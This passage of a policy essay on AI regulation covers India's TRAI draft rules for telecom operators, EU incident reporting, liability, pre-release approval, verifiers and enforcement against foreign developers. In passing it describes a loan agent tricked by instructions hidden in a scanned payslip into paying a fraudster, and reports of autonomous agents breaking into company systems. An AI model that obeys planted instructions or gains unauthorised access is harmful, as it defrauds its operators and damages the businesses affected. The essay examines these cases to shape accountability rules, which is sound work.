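### India's telecom regulator

India's sector regulators have so far mostly issued principles for AI. But on 30 October 2026 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published draft guidelines with specific duties for every licensed operator that uses AI in its network or services. Comments closed on 27 November, and the draft is not yet binding.

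Suppose an operator buys a spam filter from a foreign vendor, and an update makes it block the one-time passwords that banks send by text message, so thousands of people can't get into their accounts. Under the draft, as Legal 500's *Board-Approved Algorithms* (2026) describes it, the operator's board should already have approved an AI policy and filed it with TRAI. The operator should also have listed the filter in an inventory of all its AI systems, with a risk rating of high, medium or low. It may not use any system that isn't in the inventory, and it should have tested the update before it went live.

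After the failure, the operator would grade the incident as critical, high, moderate or low, and would have to report it to TRAI if it was critical or high. Reportable incidents would include major malfunctions and repeated failures, according to Hindustan Times' *Telecom regulatory body wants companies to report serious AI failures*. The operator would also record the incident in a central database and keep a separate record of customers' complaints and how it resolved them.

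The draft, as quoted in Financial Express' *TRAI proposes board-level AI oversight for telcos*, would make the operator "accountable for the outcome of all AI systems used by it", including those bought from vendors. Before buying a system, the operator would have to check the vendor's credibility, the system's limitations and the quality of the training data. Vendors would have to disclose any AI inside their equipment, which matters because much network equipment now contains AI features that aren't marketed as AI. Contracts would have to cover audits, inspections and incidents.

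This is a sensible way to reach vendors that TRAI doesn't license, but the draft has three important gaps:

- It gives no deadline for reporting an incident. Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* adds that TRAI has not defined the four grades either, so an operator could call the password failure "moderate" and report nothing.
- It doesn't set its own penalties. Hindustan Times reports that other laws would deal with violations, so an operator that broke only the guidelines might face no consequence.
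- It doesn't explain how the new reports would fit with the short deadlines that operators already have for security incidents.

Barik writes in *Why India wants telecom operators to report critical AI cybersecurity incidents* that India's cybersecurity agency recently found cases of autonomous agents gaining unauthorised access to Indian companies' systems, which shows why reports are needed. TRAI recommended an independent AI regulator in 2023, but the government has not created one.

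### An incident report from event to remedy

The EU's rules for high-risk systems set out in more detail the route a report takes. Suppose in 2028 a bank in an EU country uses an AI loan agent from a software supplier, and an update makes the agent refuse women who would previously have qualified.

1. An employee notices the pattern. The bank suspends the agent and tells the supplier.
2. The supplier starts to investigate. If the bank can't reach it, or gets no answer within 24 hours, the bank takes over the supplier's reporting duties, as the law firm Freshfields explains.
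3. The supplier reports to the national authority within 15 days of learning about the incident. Latham & Watkins notes that the limit is ten days if someone may have died, and two days for a widespread infringement.
4. The authority has to take appropriate measures within seven days of the report, under the European Commission's *Article 73*. It also tells the Commission and, because this case involves discrimination, the public body that protects fundamental rights.
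5. The supplier corrects the agent, and the authority can keep it off the market until then.

Up to 22 days could pass between the discovery and the authority's first measure. If the bank left the agent running and it wrongly refused loans to 20 women a day, it would turn away another 440 in that time. The bank should therefore suspend the agent immediately instead of waiting for instructions.

Correcting the agent does not help applicants it has already refused, and they may never learn that software caused the refusal. A regulator should also require the bank to find the affected applications, reconsider them and tell the applicants. Anyone who lost money could then claim compensation, in court if necessary.

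Individuals can complain to the AI Office if they give their names, and insiders such as engineers and contractors can report anonymously. A business that builds on another company's model can complain to the Commission about the developer. According to Mondaq, such a complaint can't settle who is liable, but it can give the AI Office the facts to open an inquiry.

Reporting of the summer's break-ins was less orderly. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, both developers had briefed them before going public. But Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. Both accounts could be true if the Commission didn't tell Parliament. Nearly five months after the break-in, the Commission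 was still assessing answers.

### Reporting without penalties

India's guidelines favor a system that lets companies report AI incidents without fear of punishment. Aviation has long had such a system. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential program run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. Safety officials then learn about errors that caused no accident and that nobody else would have noticed.

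A penalty-free system should produce more reports of near misses, and franker ones, because a company has less to lose by sending them. An admission such as "we ignored an alert for three days" helps other companies, but a lawyer preparing for a fine would delete it. The main drawback is that a company also faces no penalty for staying silent. The companies with the worst safety records may be the least likely to report, so a regulator could receive hundreds of reports from careful banks and none from a reckless one.

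A legal deadline makes it riskier for a company to stay silent about an incident. It should increase the number of reports about serious events, which are hard to hide, and let regulators hear about them while they can still act. But it can make the reports less useful, because a company that has two days to report will know little about the cause, and its lawyers may include only what the law requires. The EU's deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so companies may also be slow to investigate a suspicious pattern.

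Unclear risk categories cause problems in either system. The *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* argues that India's lack of a standard classification of AI risks makes reporting inefficient and discourages people from responding publicly to harm.

TRAI's draft risks both weak enforcement and less candid reports. It would make reporting compulsory but sets no deadline or specific penalty. TRAI could also use the reports for "other lawful regulatory purposes", so an operator can't be sure that an honest account won't be used as evidence against it.

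A better rule would treat a serious incident separately from a failure to report it. An operator would have three days to report the basic facts and a month to explain the cause. It would face a fine for missing a deadline or lying, but TRAI could not use a timely and honest report as evidence for a fine. Customers could still claim compensation, and the protection would not cover deliberate or reckless conduct. Near misses could go to a separate confidential system, perhaps one run by the AI Safety Institute.

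### Graded liability

When an AI system causes harm, India's guidelines recommend dividing responsibility according to the function each company performed, the level of risk, and whether the company took proper care. The guidelines do not set percentages or fixed grades of responsibility, but the Government of India lists clear liability rules among its short-term priorities.

Suppose a fraudster tricks the bank's loan agent into paying him $100,000 by hiding instructions in a scanned payslip. Three companies contributed:

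| Company | Function | What it did | Likely share of the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the model | Knew that hidden text could mislead it, and warned customers | Small |
| Software supplier | Turned the model into a loan agent | Ignored the warning and didn't screen documents | Large |
| Bank | Decided how to use the agent | Switched off human approval for large loans | Large |

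The developer's share would have been larger if it had hidden the weakness. If the agent had only answered questions about opening hours, the risk would have been lower, so everyone would have needed to take fewer precautions.

Reed and colleagues propose something similar, though they consider each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. They want the regulated firm, here the bank, to keep the main responsibility. They explain that it is often hard to decide who was careless because companies further up the supply chain may keep a weakness secret for commercial reasons or not know about it, and some faults appear only when two companies' technologies interact. Microsoft, which supplies AI and so has an interest in how much blame reaches suppliers, helped to fund this research, but the problem is real regardless of the funding.

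Under graded liability, a victim may have to sue three companies and wait while they blame one another. If each shows that it took reasonable care, the victim may get nothing. TRAI's draft avoids part of this problem by making the operator answer to the regulator for the whole outcome. A liability law could also make the operator responsible for compensation. A bank operating the system, for example, would pay a harmed customer in full, then use graded liability to recover money from the supplier and the developer. The bank is much better placed than the customer to do this because it has the contracts and the logs.

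Courts can also help where no regulator is watching, and the prospect of damages encourages care without detailed rules. But liability cannot adequately deter the worst cases. A developer worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion in damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so it has too little reason to worry about the rest. Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available to victims, though no insurer would cover an unlimited catastrophe.

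### Approval before release

Governments require a company to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball argues against treating AI the same way. Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

Ball doubts that one agency could understand all the risks of a general-purpose model, which can write software, advise patients and help attack a bank. A drug is easier to assess because it treats particular illnesses and a trial can measure whether patients recover. He also objects that the AI industry and its opponents would both lobby the agency, and he thinks control over such a fundamental technology is too much power to put in one place.

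Speed is a further problem. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to review a standard new drug in about ten months. Leading developers now release models every few months, so a review that long would often end after the model's successor was ready.

Ball is equally firm that leaving AI alone won't work. He accepts that light regulation helped America succeed with computers and the internet, but thinks AI is different. His main evidence is Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities worried the government enough for the heads of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to call an urgent meeting of bank leaders. He wants a national transparency standard for the most serious risks, government testing for threats to national security, and a network of private organisations that check developers' claims.

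Private verification would be a clear improvement on voluntary promises, but a private verifier can't stop a release. If it finds that a developer's safeguards against biological weapons don't work, and the developer plans to release the model anyway, the verifier can publish a warning. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall them.

That is the best argument for a regulator that can delay a release. Such a regulator would also put cautious developers at less of a disadvantage, because their competitors would face the same rule.

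The power to delay releases could be narrow enough to answer most of Ball's objections. The regulator would look only at a few catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. It could delay a release for 30 days if required tests were missing or had failed, and would need a judge's approval for any longer delay. Lobbying would remain a danger. Officials also tend to get more blame for a disaster than for a useful product that arrives late, which gives them a reason to delay too often. Publishing the reasons for each delay, without the dangerous details, would make both problems easier to spot.

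### Private verifiers and an industry body

A government could build on Ball's network by licensing the verifiers. Each large developer would have to pass an inspection by a licensed firm, and the state would inspect those firms and withdraw the licences of careless ones. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but it doesn't yet have such a licensing system. Private firms can pay specialists more than governments can and hire them faster, which would ease the shortage of people who can evaluate a frontier model.

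Verifiers may compete to please the companies that pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage securities paid credit rating agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave many risky securities top ratings. Assigning verifiers to developers would reduce this risk, and the state should also repeat some inspections itself.

An industry body would leave more of the enforcement to the companies themselves. The usual American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises more than 3,000 brokerage firms. It writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. It has real power because brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves most of its rules and can overturn its decisions.

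A self-regulatory body modeled on FINRA could update technical standards much faster than a legislature. But frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers. They would dominate the body, and any one of them might be able to block a rule, which is hard for one broker among thousands. Without compulsory membership, the body would be little stronger than the White House Accord. To be useful, it would need a law that bars non-members from releasing frontier models, a board with a majority of outsiders, and a public agency that could reject weak rules.

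### What compliance costs small firms

Many compliance costs barely depend on a company's size. A $500,000 outside audit would take 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but 10% for a start-up that earns $5 million. The EU's maximum fine is also proportionally larger for small developers. It is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it stays at €15 million for any developer with turnover below €500 million. For a developer with €10 million in turnover, that is one and a half times its turnover. The Commission is unlikely to impose that much because it has to keep fines proportionate, but investors may still notice the figure.

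TRAI's draft could be hard on small operators because it applies to every licence holder that uses AI. The safety committee would need members from network operations, service delivery, IT, data management, regulation and consumer affairs. A large operator has a department for each, but an internet provider with 15 employees would have to fill every seat with the same two or three people, so the committee would add little scrutiny. TRAI could let such firms name one responsible person and use a shared inventory of common products.

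The usual solution is a threshold, such as the $500 million revenue test in California and Illinois. In a draft of the EU's July amendment, the Council of the European Union (2026) extended some of the Act's relief for small companies to slightly larger ones. A company's small size is a reasonable basis for reducing its paperwork, but not for relaxing its containment requirements.

There is little good evidence on what these duties cost, because most are new or have not taken effect. Evidence of capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it, is easier to find in lawmaking than in enforcement. Removing independent audits from SB 53 helped large developers, although the higher revenue threshold helped smaller ones too. Large companies may also support strict rules that they can afford and their competitors can't.

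Regulators can also come to depend on companies for knowledge. A small evaluation unit that relies on developers' own test results will tend to see the risks as developers describe them, even if nobody lobbies it. Hiring more technical staff would help, as would limiting how soon staff can move from the regulator to a company it supervised.

### Reaching foreign developers

A country that mainly uses foreign models can still set conditions on what happens inside its borders.

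The EU's most powerful enforcement tool is control over access to its market. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to any provider that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects developers to have appointed a representative, which gives officials someone to contact. Other laws can also apply to the same companies. In August the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because it had passed 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the additional duties and could face fines of up to 6% of its global revenue.

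The threat of penalties works only if a developer would rather comply than leave the market. The EU is large enough for most companies to stay, and India is also a very large market. A small country that demanded expensive local tests might get new models later or not at all. Such a country would do better to accept another regulator's test results and ask for extra tests only where local conditions differ, such as in its languages.

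Foreign governments may also retaliate. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under its digital competition rules, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A smaller country would find such a threat harder to ignore.

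Public procurement is a less confrontational way to enforce these duties, because a government can choose what it buys. An Indian ministry could buy AI services only from developers that agree to share their safety frameworks, report incidents within three days and help move the ministry's data to a competitor. Several ministries buying together would have more bargaining power. These conditions would apply only to the government's own contracts, though a developer that has already prepared the documents may be willing to give them to other customers.

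Local deployers are the easiest to control. TRAI can impose duties on an Indian operator, and the operator can pass them on to a foreign vendor by contract. Legal 500 expects vendors to resist some of these duties, because audits could expose trade secrets and many of their systems run outside India. A large operator might get the vendor to agree, but a small one buying access to a frontier model will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. The regulator should therefore write the clauses itself and bar every operator from buying without them, so that the vendor has to negotiate with the whole sector.

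None of these enforcement measures works well against someone who downloads an open-weight model and uses it for crime, since that person has no supplier, licence or public contract to lose. Ordinary criminal law still applies, but the police would have to find the person first.
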